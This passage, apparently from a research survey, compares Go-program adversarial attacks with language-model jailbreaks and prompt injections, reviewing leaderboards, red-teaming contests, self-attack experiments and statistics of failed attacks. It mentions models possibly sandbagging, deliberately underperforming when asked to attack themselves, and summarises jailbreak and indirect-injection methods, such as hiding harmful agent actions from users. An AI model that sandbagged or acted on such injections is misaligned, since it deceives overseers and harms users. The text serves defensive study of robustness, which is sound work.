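Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, combined the two types of network. Their program cut an existing attacker's success rate from 70% to 24% and played better than a conventional network. But Tseng and colleagues say the program is still vulnerable, and that the test used a set of cyclic positions from the earlier work. A fixed test is weak evidence that the program would resist a newly trained attacker, since KataGo's first patch had also stopped the old attacker.

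KataGo's website lists stronger networks from March and April 2026, but no one appears to have published an attempt to train a new attacker against them, so their robustness is unknown.

The simplest fix, a rule in ordinary code against passing too early, also has the best record. When Wang and colleagues trained a new attacker against KataGo with this rule, the attacker won no games by getting KataGo to pass early. KataGo played about as well with the rule as without it. The rule did not fix KataGo's weakness with cyclic groups, and nobody has written a similar rule for them. That would be much harder, because surrounding an opponent's stones is usually good play.

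### Why playing itself didn't reveal the weakness

Tseng and colleagues think self-play is a likely cause, because a program has little reason to explore when its only opponents are equally strong and judge positions the same way. The cyclic attack supports this explanation, because the attacker has to accept a position that looks hopeless. In one game that Wang and colleagues analysed, KataGo estimated its own chance of winning at above 90% before the tenth move. A copy of KataGo playing the attacker's side would judge the position the same way and choose different moves. Few training games therefore contain the loops used in this attack, and the network never learns that it misjudges them.

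Self-play finds weaknesses that come up in its own games, which is probably why the crude attacks stopped working as KataGo improved. Playing well shows that a program can handle the positions that good play leads to, but it is much weaker evidence that the program can handle positions that arise only when an opponent makes moves the program would not make.

In a second case, the "gift" attack makes KataGo give up two stones for no reason, and a rule against repeating an earlier position then stops KataGo from recapturing. That rule rarely decides a normal game, so self-play probably gave the network little practice with it, even though the network's input marks the moves the rule forbids.

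The network was capable of learning about both attacks. The first attacker was a very weak player, but its own network predicted the results of the early-pass games almost perfectly. Devoting one training game in 1,250 to the original cyclic attack was enough to protect KataGo from it.

However, lack of practice can't be the whole explanation, because KataGo stayed vulnerable to new cyclic attacks after training on many old ones. The new attacks differ in the size and position of the loop and in the stones inside it. These differences hardly matter to a person, who can respond just as easily each time by capturing the stones inside before the loop is captured. The network seems to have learned particular shapes instead of the general idea. Adversarial training of language models by Howe and colleagues had a similar weakness, since moving the attack text to the start of the input was enough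 to get past it.

The Nash equilibrium argument gives KataGo no guarantee either, because the opponent in training switched only to strategies that KataGo's own judgement recommended.

### Where the comparison with language models breaks down

KataGo trained only against itself, with one fixed aim. The developer of a language model can use many attackers and defenders, as OpenAI did with GPT-Red, and can invite outside teams to try attacks that the model would not try. Go researchers could similarly use a varied population of players, which Tseng and colleagues recommend but didn't test.

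Language models also learn first from human writing, which includes accounts of fraud, manipulation and jailbreaks. Their training data therefore contains attacks that they would never have found through self-play. KataGo learned from its own games, so it had no such examples until people added cyclic positions to its training by hand.

The Go attackers could also practise for as long as they liked against a fixed copy of the program, whereas a company that hosts a language model can end such practice early.

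Developers can also limit what a successful attack achieves. *AutoDojo* (2026), a benchmark whose prompt injections adapt to each defence, notes that an attacker can start again against a detector trained on earlier attacks. The most robust defences in its tests restricted where the information in each of the model's actions could come from, instead of trying to recognise malicious text. Like the rule against passing, such a restriction works even if the network doesn't recognise the attack.

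Other differences make language models harder to protect than Go programs. They accept almost any text, while a Go player never has more than 361 points to choose from. Their developers must also decide which requests are harmful, while a Go program only has to win. Even so, several years of work on a single known weakness in Go programs have not yet produced a network that a new attacker couldn't beat.

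## Robustness measured on released models

An AI system can play Go very well and still be vulnerable to attack. Outsiders can check whether the same is true of commercial language models, because anyone with an account can attack them. Most of these tests use people or fixed sets of prompts as the attackers, not the model itself. They therefore measure whether newer and more capable models are harder to break, but not whether those models are better at attacking themselves.

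### One set of attacks for every company's model

FAR.AI's leaderboard runs the same attacks on several companies' models. Timm and colleagues collected 67 jailbreak techniques, most of them adapted from papers, code repositories and online forums. Twenty-three carry the harmful request and can work alone. The others add something to the request, such as a false claim of authority, an encoding or a follow-up message. The techniques can be combined in more than 100 million ways, so the team drew 1,000 combinations at random and asked one experienced red-teamer to assemble 500 more.

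The requests covered five fields: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyberattacks. To save money, the team tested in three rounds. Within a field, a combination had to work on at least 4 of 8 requests, then half of 24 others, and finally three quarters of all 72, which was the threshold for a universal jailbreak.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Among the expert's 500 | Estimated cost of finding one at random |
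|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Above $14,200 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Above $14,200 |

Human skill made a big difference against the two weaker models. The expert's combinations were universal 12 times as often as random ones against Grok and 26 times as often against Gemini, although the expert had not tailored them to any model. The expert's combinations mostly exploited the same weak points as the random ones, but more reliably. Across the ten pairings of one of these models with a field, the two sets of success rates had a rank correlation of 0.93.

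The judging program undercounted successful attacks. When the team checked it against 600 replies that people had labelled, it had missed 24% of them and counted 2.3% of the failed attacks as successes. In biology it missed a third of the successful attacks. At that rate, even an attack that worked on all 72 biology requests would score only about 67%, below the 75% threshold. The program must sometimes miss fewer, because the expert's combinations included ten universal jailbreaks in biology for the older Grok 4.3. Still, its misses may partly explain why random search found none in biology for any of the four models in the table.

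### What the prices measure

The $58 and $278 are averages: the money spent on random combinations divided by the number of universal jailbreaks found. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI's announcement, gives an even lower figure of $24 for Grok 4.5 in the cyber field. An average of this kind treats ten slight variations on one idea as ten discoveries, so Timm and colleagues also estimated what an attacker would pay who tries combinations one at a time and stops at the first that works:

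cost = *c* · [8 + *s* · (103 − 8)] · (*V*/*W*) · *R*

Here *c* is the price of one attempt and *s* is the share of combinations that pass a first check on 8 requests. Those that pass go on to a second check on 103 requests, enough to tell an attack that works 85% of the time from one that works 75%. *V* is the number of combinations in the pool, *W* is the number expected to pass both checks, and *R* corrects for near-duplicates. *R* is 1 if the successful combinations are all distinct and larger otherwise.

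Breaking Grok 4.5 in the cyber field costs $206 under this method. Without the first check, the attacker pays for 103 requests every time and the cost rises to $954. The estimate is therefore $24, $206 or $954, depending on what we assume about the attacker. The models ranked in the same order under every setting the team tried, so the ranking is more reliable than the dollar figures.

The $14,200, by contrast, is a minimum cost that depends on the size of the test. If none of 1,000 random combinations works, we can be 95% confident that fewer than about 3 in 1,000 from that pool would work, and the formula converts this limit into a minimum cost. Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro have the same minimum in biology, where random search also found nothing against them. If ten times as many combinations had been tried and failed, the minimum would have been about ten times higher for the same models.

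### Capable models with weak safeguards

Timm and colleagues also tested three older models, and the results suggest that capability was not the main reason Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were robust. Their predecessors, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, had no universal jailbreaks either. In biology, the expert's combinations produced ten universal jailbreaks on Grok 4.3 and none on Grok 4.5, but in each of the other four fields the number stayed about the same or rose. A general gain in understanding should have helped in all five fields, so the improvement in biology seems to have come from work on that field.

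DeepSeek-V4-Pro, an open Chinese model, is a more extreme case. The UK AI Security Institute found in 2026 that it does about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier (*Updates on AISI's work*). For FAR.AI, Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine (2026) tested the model's safeguards in *Security Stress Test*. It refused every harmful request they made directly, but three simple jailbreaks, which took an attacker between 15 minutes and two and a half hours to prepare, succeeded 98% to 100% of the time in every field.

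The 15-minute attack was a jailbreak that someone had posted on social media for the previous version, DeepSeek-V3.2, and it worked on V4-Pro without changes. The jailbroken model kept nearly all its ability in biology, chemistry and coding. A developer with a model this capable could have blocked a jailbreak that was already public, so the failure is stronger evidence about DeepSeek's priorities than about what the model could have learned to resist.

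FAR.AI credits the robustness of the strongest models to more than a year of work on layers of protection. In May 2025, Anthropic added filters to Claude Opus 4 that screen its inputs and outputs, and two months later OpenAI introduced a multilayered system with ChatGPT Agent. This explanation is plausible, but nobody has published what each company spends on safeguards, so the evidence for it is mostly that robustness varies in ways that capability can't explain.

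### Two public competitions

Public competitions test more models and draw on more people's ideas than one team can. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou et al., 2025) reports on a contest that Gray Swan held with the UK AI Security Institute in March and April 2025. Almost 2,000 people competed for $171,800 in prizes by attacking AI agents built on 22 models. In 44 scenarios, they tried to make an agent break its rules, for example by revealing another patient's medical records. More than 62,000 of about 1.8 million attempts succeeded. Every model failed repeatedly in every kind of scenario.

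That is 3.4% of attempts. The paper's overall attack success rate is higher, at 12.7%, because it is calculated per session, and a contestant could make several attempts in a session. The rate was 5.7% when contestants typed the attack to the agent themselves and 27.1% when they hid it in material the agent read.

The organisers then picked 4,700 of the best attacks and replayed them on 19 models. One attack per scenario broke a model in 20% to 60% of scenarios, and ten attacks per scenario broke most models in nearly all of them. Two of the models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o4-mini, had not been in the contest, so the attacks also worked on models that the attackers had not targeted.

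A second contest, described in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026), covered only indirect prompt injections. In it, 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. To succeed, an attack had to make the agent do something harmful, and this contest added the requirement that the agent's final answer to the user show no sign of it. In one scenario, the agent had to mark an email about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of its summary.

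The contestants could see the whole conversation before writing the attack, an advantage a real attacker would lack. Even so, only 8,648 attempts succeeded. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Contestants broke Gemini in all 37 scenarios included in the results, and Opus in 13. Successes against each model grew roughly in line with attempts, so there was no sign that contestants were running out of attacks that worked. In a copy of a similar contest, OpenAI's GPT-Red had a far higher success rate than people did, so these figures are not upper limits for automated attackers.

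Dziemian and colleagues also took attacks that had succeeded on one model and replayed them on others. The 44 attacks that had beaten Opus 4.5 worked 44% to 81% of the time on each of the other models. None of the attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL, a much weaker target, worked on Opus 4.5. People who can experiment freely only on weak models therefore learn little that helps them attack the strongest ones.

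### How much capability explains

Robustness in both competitions has been compared with scores on GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult science questions. For the first, the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) gives an R² of 0.097, which means that differences in capability account for about a tenth of the variation in robustness. In the second, the correlation between capability and attack success was −0.31, which gives an R² of about 0.10. In both, the more capable models tended to be slightly harder to break.

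These results can't support the claim that capability doesn't bring robustness, though people often cite them for it. With only 13 models, a measured correlation of −0.31 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.74 to +0.29. Capability would strongly predict robustness if the true value were −0.74, while more capable models would be somewhat easier to attack if it were +0.29. All the models were also fairly recent products of large companies, so they covered a narrow range of capability, which makes any effect harder to see.

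Comparisons between individual models are more informative. Zou and colleagues note that o3-mini and o4-mini are about equally capable but differ substantially in robustness. They also note that GPT-4.5, which they describe as ten times the size of GPT-4o, is not correspondingly harder to attack. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 both scored around 85% on GPQA, but in the second contest attacks succeeded nearly twice as often on Gemini as on Kimi.

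The clearest evidence comes from attacks on a single model, where capability can't vary. In his talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies (2025), who leads the institute's red team, described a model that took the team about 5 hours to jailbreak for biological misuse and about 10 minutes for other kinds of harm. The company had built extra protection for biology. This 30-fold difference within one model is larger than the differences between most models in the competitions, although the two measures use different units.

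Capability may still matter when developers put similar effort into safety. Within Anthropic's Claude 4.5 family, attacks in the second contest succeeded 0.5% of the time against Opus, the most capable model, 1.0% against Sonnet and 1.3% against Haiku, the smallest. Models from one company probably go through similar safety training, and Ganguli et al. and Howe et al. both found signs that larger models gain more from it. But the comparison covers only three models, and Anthropic may also have put more work into protecting Opus.

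### Hours of expert work

Defence made a large gain in 2025, measured by the time an expert needs to break a model. The UK AI Security Institute compared two leading systems released six months apart. An expert needed 10 minutes to find and apply a known jailbreak that worked on the first system across requests about biological misuse. The second system required a new jailbreak, which took the expert more than 7 hours to invent, about 40 times as long.

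This comparison covers one pair of systems, in the field that companies defend best. Other systems released at about the same time could still be broken with simple, widely available jailbreaks. The institute had also found a universal jailbreak for every system it had tested. Davies expected attacks to become more sophisticated as defences improved.

The institute's list of publications up to late October 2026 includes no second edition of the report, but news reports give a later figure for a different field. According to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), the red team got OpenAI's newest chatbot to give hacking advice after about six hours. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* probably describes the same break, a universal jailbreak that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied.

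A few weeks later, FAR.AI ran its 1,500 combinations on GPT-5.5 and found no universal jailbreak in any field, including cyber. OpenAI may have fixed the weakness by then. But the two results would be consistent even if it hadn't, because the institute's experts could study the model and change their approach, while FAR.AI's attacks were fixed in advance. Timm and colleagues left out adaptive methods because running them across so many requests would have cost too much. These methods include Boundary Point Jailbreaking, which the institute introduced in February 2026 as an automated way to find universal jailbreaks for the best-defended systems.

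A fixed pool of attacks probably omits the ones that matter for well-defended models. In *A red-team study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 models*, most of the attacks that still worked were adaptive. A score of zero on FAR.AI's test therefore shows that a company has dealt with the common attacks. It can't show which of two robust models is harder to break, because both score zero.

### The dispute over Claude Fable 5

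In June 2026 a single jailbreak led to one of the most capable models being unavailable for more than two weeks. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #76* describes the sequence of events. Anthropic released Fable 5 on June 9. Amazon then reportedly found a jailbreak that let people use the model to search for software vulnerabilities, which its safeguards were meant to prevent. On June 12 the US government barred people who are not US citizens from using Fable 5 and Claude Mythos, a version without the safeguards. Anthropic could not tell who was a citizen, so it suspended access for everyone.

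Anthropic didn't deny that the jailbreak worked, but called it "narrow" and argued that it gave no more help with malicious activity than other public models did. The government lifted the restrictions on June 30, after working with Anthropic on a system to detect and block jailbreak attempts. Users regained access to the model the next day. Anthropic also called for a "shared industry framework" for judging how severe a jailbreak is.

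The two sides were applying different standards. By FAR.AI's definition, a jailbreak that works on only one kind of cyber request isn't universal and wouldn't count against Fable 5. But it can matter to a government worried about cyberattacks if that kind of request finds exploitable flaws. Averaging the success rate over many requests hides this difference because it gives every request the same weight.

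Anthropic's comparison with other models is partly reasonable, since a jailbreak does little extra harm if the same help is available elsewhere. But it makes the severity of a jailbreak depend on what competitors have released. The comparison also becomes harder to defend as a company's model becomes more capable than its competitors' models, because a jailbreak then provides help that no other public model can give. More capable models therefore need to be more robust to keep the risk the same.

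The leaderboard lists no universal jailbreaks for Fable 5, but FAR.AI tested it in the week of July 13, after Anthropic had added the new detection system. The June version, without that system, might have done worse. If so, the product became more robust within a month without becoming more capable.

### The models of autumn 2026

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* covers newer models. The company has tried to jailbreak 54 models into helping with chemical or biological weapons, and it keeps the test items private so that developers can't train on them. Each figure below is the chance that a single attempt succeeds.

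| Model, released in November 2026 | Chemical | Biological |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 3.3% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 6.2% |

If attempts were independent, an attacker seeking help with chemical weapons would need about 49 attempts for an even chance of success against GPT-6.2 Astra and 12 against Gemini 4 Neon. In Gray Swan's public contest in late November, attackers' success rates per attempt across 24 models ranged from 0.3% against GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% against Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. The spread across models is still far larger than the differences between OpenAI's two latest models.

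On December 1, the testing company Artificial Analysis launched an index that covers 56 models and combines five evaluations, one of which uses common jailbreak techniques. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) explains that a model gains points for refusing harmful requests and for answering harmless ones, so it can't get a top score by refusing everything. The company tests closed models through their developers' services and runs open models on its own machines, without safety filters.

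That fairly represents what an attacker faces, because anyone who downloads an open model can leave the filters out, but it is a poor way to compare the models themselves. If a closed model does better than an open one, the closed model may be more robust, or its filter may have stopped attacks that the model would have let through. FAR.AI's leaderboard has the same problem even though all its models are closed, because companies attach different filters.

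OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59% of requests in the company's own tests of cyber jailbreaks. FAR.AI found no universal cyber jailbreak for the same model in July, but it tested the whole product, which includes classifiers that read the model's internal activity for signs of cyber abuse. These classifiers probably stopped much of what the model itself would have answered, though OpenAI's attacks may also have been harder.

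GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September, refused 91.5% of the requests in the same test, so it failed to refuse 8.5%, about a fifth of Sol's share. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes Astra as "significantly more robust" than Sol to jailbreaks, including in longer interactions, and to prompt injections. Astra is also much more capable than Sol. It was the first OpenAI model to reach the company's "Critical" level for cyber ability, and it scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests the ability to exploit software flaws. Kurakin and colleagues had linked that test to skill at writing attacks.

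Capability and robustness rose together from one model to the next, but the gain in capability may not have caused the gain in robustness. OpenAI credits new training techniques for the higher refusal rate. The company also delayed parts of Astra's development and release for several weeks while it strengthened the safeguards, and it attacked the model with its latest automated red-teaming systems. Its rules require stronger protection for a model at the Critical level. Under rules like these, greater capability leads to more safety work, so newer models would become more robust even if capability itself did nothing to improve robustness.

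OpenAI could separate the two effects by giving GPT-5.6 Sol the same safety training as Astra and testing both models without filters. Any remaining difference in robustness would be a much better estimate of the effect of capability.

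## What a model's attacks on itself can establish

Outsiders carried out most of the attacks in the last section. A developer that has its model attack itself can train the model on the attacks that worked or cite a low success rate as evidence that the model is safe.

An attacker used for training only has to find some real failures. If it finds 50 weaknesses and misses 500, the developer can still repair the 50. But the same test would be badly misleading as evidence that the model resists attack, because outsiders may find any of the 500 it missed. A low success rate is reassuring only if the attacker would probably have found the weaknesses that other attackers will find.

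OpenAI uses GPT-Red both to train its models and to measure how well they resist attack. The measurement is less informative for a model such as GPT-5.6, because the model has already trained on GPT-Red's attacks and because GPT-Red is a generation older.

### The target as critic and as author

An attacker with several attempts has to work out why the last one failed and then write a better one. In *The Target Agent Is Its Own Best Critic but a Poor Proposer*, Kang, Rawls and colleagues (2026) tested how well a target does each job.

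They tried each job in the target's own session and in a fresh session of the same model. The target's session still contained its instructions, tool results and often the reasoning that had led it to resist. The fresh session contained only what the testing program passed on. The attacker and the target were therefore always the same model.

The targets were AI agents working in simulated telecom, office, customer-management and coding systems. Some ran on Gemini 3.1 Pro and others on GPT-5.1. The researchers tested the GPT-5.1 agents in two agent frameworks, OpenAI's Agents SDK and OpenClaw. An attack counted only if it achieved its malicious goal in the simulated system.

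| Who explains the last failure | Who writes the next attack | Attack success | Tasks refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh session | Fresh session | 57.3% | – |
| Target's session | Fresh session | **63.2%** | 13.9% |
| Target's session | Target's session | 46.2% | 47.8% |

The target explained its own behaviour well, and its explanations raised the attack success rate by 6 points overall. The gain was larger for hidden instructions (49% to 57%) than for direct misuse (73% to 76%). An agent can fail to follow a hidden instruction for many reasons, such as a tool error or a conflicting rule, and these failures often look the same from outside.

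Much of this advantage came from the reasoning in the session. When the researchers removed that reasoning before asking for an explanation, the success rate fell by 6 to 17 percentage points, including a fall from 42% to 25% for direct attacks on Claude Opus 4.7. As with OpenAI's Atlas attacker, access to the reasoning gives the developer an advantage over most outsiders.

The target did badly when it had to turn its own explanation into an attack, partly because it refused more often. In OpenClaw, GPT-5.1 refused almost no tasks when a fresh session wrote the attacks, but refused 84% when the target's session wrote them. In the Agents SDK, the target's session refused only 3.6% of tasks, yet success in direct attacks still fell from 85.5% to 60.6%. Kang and colleagues consider this consistent with sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does worse than it could, but they don't claim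 to know the motive. The attacks may also have been worse simply because the model was distracted by a session full of reasons to resist.

On a smaller set of tasks with GPT-5.5, letting the target's session write the attacks lowered their success rate by only 2 to 11 points. In direct attacks, a target that did both jobs did better than a fresh session that did both. So the title's "poor proposer" may describe GPT-5.1 better than it describes models in general. Kang and colleagues give no margins of error. Their detailed results for direct attacks also repeat the telecom figures under the office tasks, apparently by mistake, so the overall rates are more reliable than the breakdown by field.

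The table's three rows give self-attack success rates for the same models, ranging from 46% to 63%. A developer that asks a model to attack itself within one conversation will therefore probably underestimate how easy the model is to break. A better method would be to have the target explain each failure and a separate session write the next attack.

*Involuntary Jailbreak* (Guo, Li and Kankanhalli, 2026) tests a different kind of request, a single prompt that leads a model to write questions it would normally refuse and then answer them. The prompt worked on almost all the leading models tested, including Claude Opus 4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4.1. In a case study from the paper's earlier version (2025), a leading model correctly described the prompt as a likely jailbreak when asked about it, even though the prompt worked on that model.

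When a model attacks itself, each harmful answer is a real failure, so the attacks are an easy source of training data. A lack of harmful answers is poor evidence of safety, however, because the model also generates the questions. If no harmful answer about poisons appears, the model may be robust on that subject, or it may never have generated a question about it.

### Shared blind spots

An attacker may also miss a weakness because it has the same weakness, as when KataGo never played towards the positions it misjudged. Much of the evidence on shared errors in language models comes from exam questions rather than attacks.

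Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured how similar models' mistakes are. Simple agreement is a poor measure, because two accurate models agree often just by being right. Their measure, called CAPA, subtracts the agreement we would expect by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Observed agreement is the chance that both models pick the same option, calculated from the probability each assigns to every option. Expected agreement is what that chance would be for two unrelated models with the same accuracy. If two unrelated models each score 80% on questions with ten options, both will be right on 64% of questions and both will pick the same wrong option on about 0.4%, so their expected agreement is 64.4%. If two models with those scores actually agree 75% of the time, κ is (0.75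 − 0.644)/(1 − 0.644), or about 0.3. A κ of 0 means no more agreement than chance, and 1 is the maximum.

Goel and colleagues divided 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with others in its group from different developers. Models in the more accurate groups made more similar mistakes. Question difficulty explained little of this trend.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, found the same pattern. On one leaderboard with 71 models, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. More accurate models shared more errors, even when they came from different companies. Both studies used data from the same Hugging Face leaderboard, so they are not fully independent, but Kim and colleagues also found the pattern in two other datasets.

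There is some evidence that similar models share weaknesses to attack. *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* (2025) compared 20 open models in pairs. Jailbreaks transferred well between every pair with highly similar internal representations.

A model can still find a weakness that it shares with its target. It can write an attack that would fool itself, and knowing what fools it may even help it attack a closely related model. It misses the weakness only if the weakness also keeps it from thinking of the attack or from recognising that the attack worked. None of these studies measures how often a model fails to think of such an attack.

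Failing to recognise a successful attack is a better-documented problem. Goel and colleagues found that judging models gave higher scores to models that made mistakes similar to their own, even after accounting for accuracy. Kim and colleagues found that judges marked wrong answers as correct when they would have given the same wrong answer. If judges have the same trouble with harmful replies, a developer that uses one model as attacker, target and judge could miss successful attacks. Using an unrelated judge or, where possible, checking what happened in the simulated system would reduce this risk.

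### How much a second attacker adds

Adding a model from another company may help less than expected. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, had 15 open models judge whether claims were true. In one version of the test, the correlation between two models' errors was 0.36 within a model family and 0.26 across families. But the share of false claims that both models accepted was nearly the same, 9.8% within families and 8.9% across them.

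If *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two models' error rates and ρ is the correlation between their errors, the chance that both make the same error is

*p*₁*p*₂ + ρ√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

The same formula works for two attackers if an "error" means missing a weakness. Suppose each misses 20% of the target's weaknesses. With a correlation of 0.36 between their errors, 9.8% of the weaknesses escape both attackers, and with 0.26, 8.2% do. If the second attacker misses only 10%, the share that escapes both falls to 6.3%, even with the higher correlation. In this example, choosing a more skilled second attacker helps more than choosing a less similar one.

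Developers can also choose models that differ from one another. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, estimated how differently 38 models write by measuring how well their replies compress together. Majority votes by the groups of five that wrote most differently gave about a tenth fewer wrong answers than votes by equally capable groups.

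Red-teaming has an advantage over these voting systems because it doesn't need a majority. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84% of questions, less than the best single model's 90.5%, but at least one of the 15 was right on 98.4%. In red-teaming, the developer finds a weakness if just one attacker in 15 breaks the target and the judge notices.

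### What zero successes can prove

Suppose an attacker makes *n* independent attempts and all of them fail. If each attempt had a probability *p* of working, the chance of this result would be (1 − *p*)^*n*. We can rule out, with 95% confidence, any *p* that would make it less likely than 5%. Setting (1 − *p*)^*n* equal to 0.05 gives

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

because −log(0.05) is almost exactly 3. With 3,000 failed attempts, the upper limit is 0.1%. This limit is not an estimate of the true rate, which may be far lower. But if outsiders made a million attempts of the same kind, a rate of 0.1% would give them about 1,000 successes.

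Drug regulators use the same rule when no patient in a trial has had a particular side effect. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises reviewers to also ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for side effects. Red-teamers likewise have to ask how thoroughly they looked for attacks.

The rule applies to independent attempts, which may be far fewer than the number of prompts. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, points out that an expert who sends 100 prompts, each based on the reply to the last, has made only one independent trial. Prompts that share a template also carry less information than unrelated ones. If groups of *m* similar prompts have a correlation of *r* within each group, a rough correction is to divide the number of prompts by 1 + (*m* − 1)*r*.

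| How the attacker used 3,000 prompts | Independent trials | Upper limit on success |
|---|---|---|
| Unrelated prompts | 3,000 | 0.1% of prompts |
| 300 groups of ten similar prompts, correlation 0.1 | About 1,580 | About 0.19% of prompts |
| 30 campaigns of 100 prompts, each based on the last reply | 30 | 9.5% of campaigns |

Careful attackers are still at least as informative as careless ones, despite the last row. A campaign is a much harder test than a single prompt, so its limit applies to a more serious threat.

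A finding of zero successes also depends on the judge. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) drew 100 replies to each request and reports a success rate of 100% when judged by keywords but 50% when judged by a language model. If a judge misses 24% of successes, as FAR.AI's did, the limit of 0.1% rises to 0.13%. It rises further if the misses are concentrated in one kind of attack.

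Most importantly, the limit applies only to attacks like those in the test. In the Gemini experiments, Gemini 3.8 Flash broke Gemini 4 Argon in none of 100 scenarios within 150 tests. By the rule, 3.8 Flash's true success rate was probably below 3%. Argon then broke itself in 13 of the 100. Both results can be correct because the 3% limit covered only 3.8 Flash's attacks. More tests with 3.8 Flash would have lowered that limit, but it still would not have applied to Argon's attacks.

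### When a failed attack is informative

Kaur proposes comparing how often an attacker breaks unsafe models with how often it breaks acceptably safe ones. Suppose a campaign breaks 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones. If it fails against a target, the odds that the target is unsafe fall by a factor of nine (0.9/0.1). If the campaign instead breaks 85% of safe models, a failure lowers the odds by a factor of only 1.5, and five failures in a row are weaker evidence than one failure of the first campaign. Both campaigns break 90% of unsafe models, so that rate can't be used to tell them apart.

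A weak attacker's failures are even less evidence of safety. If it breaks 10% of unsafe models and 5% of safe ones, a failure lowers the odds that a model is unsafe by a factor of 1.06. A developer whose model can't break itself therefore needs to know which other models it can break.

### Proposals for practice

The evidence so far supports measuring a new model's skill as an attacker before release. The developer could give each model the same tools, remove its refusals and run it against older models with known weaknesses. Because an attacking model may still refuse or hold back, the developer must check that it is trying before treating its failures as evidence of low skill. This check would have caught the released version of Qwen3.5 9B, which held back on almost every request. The developer would also need to replace the older targets from time to time. Even the weakest Gemini attacker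 broke Gemini 3.6 Flash in most scenarios, so that target is of little use for telling good attackers apart.

Another proposal is that the attacker should be at least as capable as the target. Argon's attacks on itself are good evidence for this. But attack training matters as well as general capability, as GPT-Red and the beginner-level program that beat KataGo both showed. The best candidate is a version of the target that has been through attack training. Building one after the target is finished takes time and, as with GPT-Red, a lot of compute. A developer without the time or compute could at least take a copy of the target, remove its refusals and let it practise attacking.

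Developers should also keep some attackers out of training. Kaur recommends reporting success rates for families of attacks that the model has not trained on. OpenAI did this in part by keeping GPT-Red's strongest attacks for testing, but those attacks still came from GPT-Red. Holding back a whole attacker would be a better test, preferably a human team or an attacker built from a different model.

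A developer that keeps an attacker out of training so it can be used for testing leaves weaknesses in the model that training could have removed. If the developer then trains on those attacks just before release, the test results no longer apply to the released model. The developer can compromise by repairing the most dangerous failures immediately and training the next model on the rest, then using a new attacker for the next test.

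Results also go out of date. OpenAI noted in 2024 that red-teaming captures risks at one moment. Developers should therefore repeat their tests whenever someone releases a stronger open-weight model. This is one of the easier proposals to carry out, since the scenarios and judges already exist. Retesting helps most with hosted models, which the developer can retrain or withdraw. If people have already downloaded a model, the developer can only warn them about what the retest finds.

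Human and outside teams can look for problems that nobody asked a model to find. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) reports that testers of GPT-4o's speech feature found cases in which the model unintentionally imitated the user's voice. People's mistakes also seem to be less alike than models' mistakes. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of three leading models, and cites 0.1 to 0.3 as typical for people. Forecasting is very different from attacking, but the gap is large enough to make human teams worth including even if, as Panfilov and colleagues predict, they fall behind models in skill.

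Outside teams also have less reason to want a good result, but their findings still need a shared definition of a successful attack. Shortly after Claude Fable 5 launched, a hacker claimed to have jailbroken it, and Anthropic replied that this was not a real jailbreak, according to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*.

### The case for relying on the model

The main argument for self-red-teaming is that it is the only kind of red-teaming that improves as the model does. In its announcement of GPT-Red, OpenAI argues that people take too long to design attacks and can't produce enough of them for training, and that its latest models have already reached the top of commonly used robustness tests. People also find it harder to judge the results, since recognising a dangerous answer in advanced biology takes more knowledge than recognising an insult. If each model produces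 a stronger attacker, testing can keep pace with new models.

This is a strong argument for self-red-teaming, because an attacker that stops improving eventually breaks nothing, and its failures stop being informative. But other attackers also improve, including other companies' models and the people who work with them. Goel and colleagues' findings weaken this objection somewhat, since different companies' models appear to make more similar mistakes as they improve.

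The argument also assumes that a better attacker looks for more kinds of weakness, when it may only find more examples of the kinds it already looks for. One possible remedy, suggested in *Position* (Pres, Li and colleagues, 2026), is to train models to describe their own behaviour accurately, including the inputs on which they fail. But the training can only compare a model's descriptions with its behaviour on inputs that somebody has tried, so the developer would still need other attackers to check the rest.

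### What developers say they do

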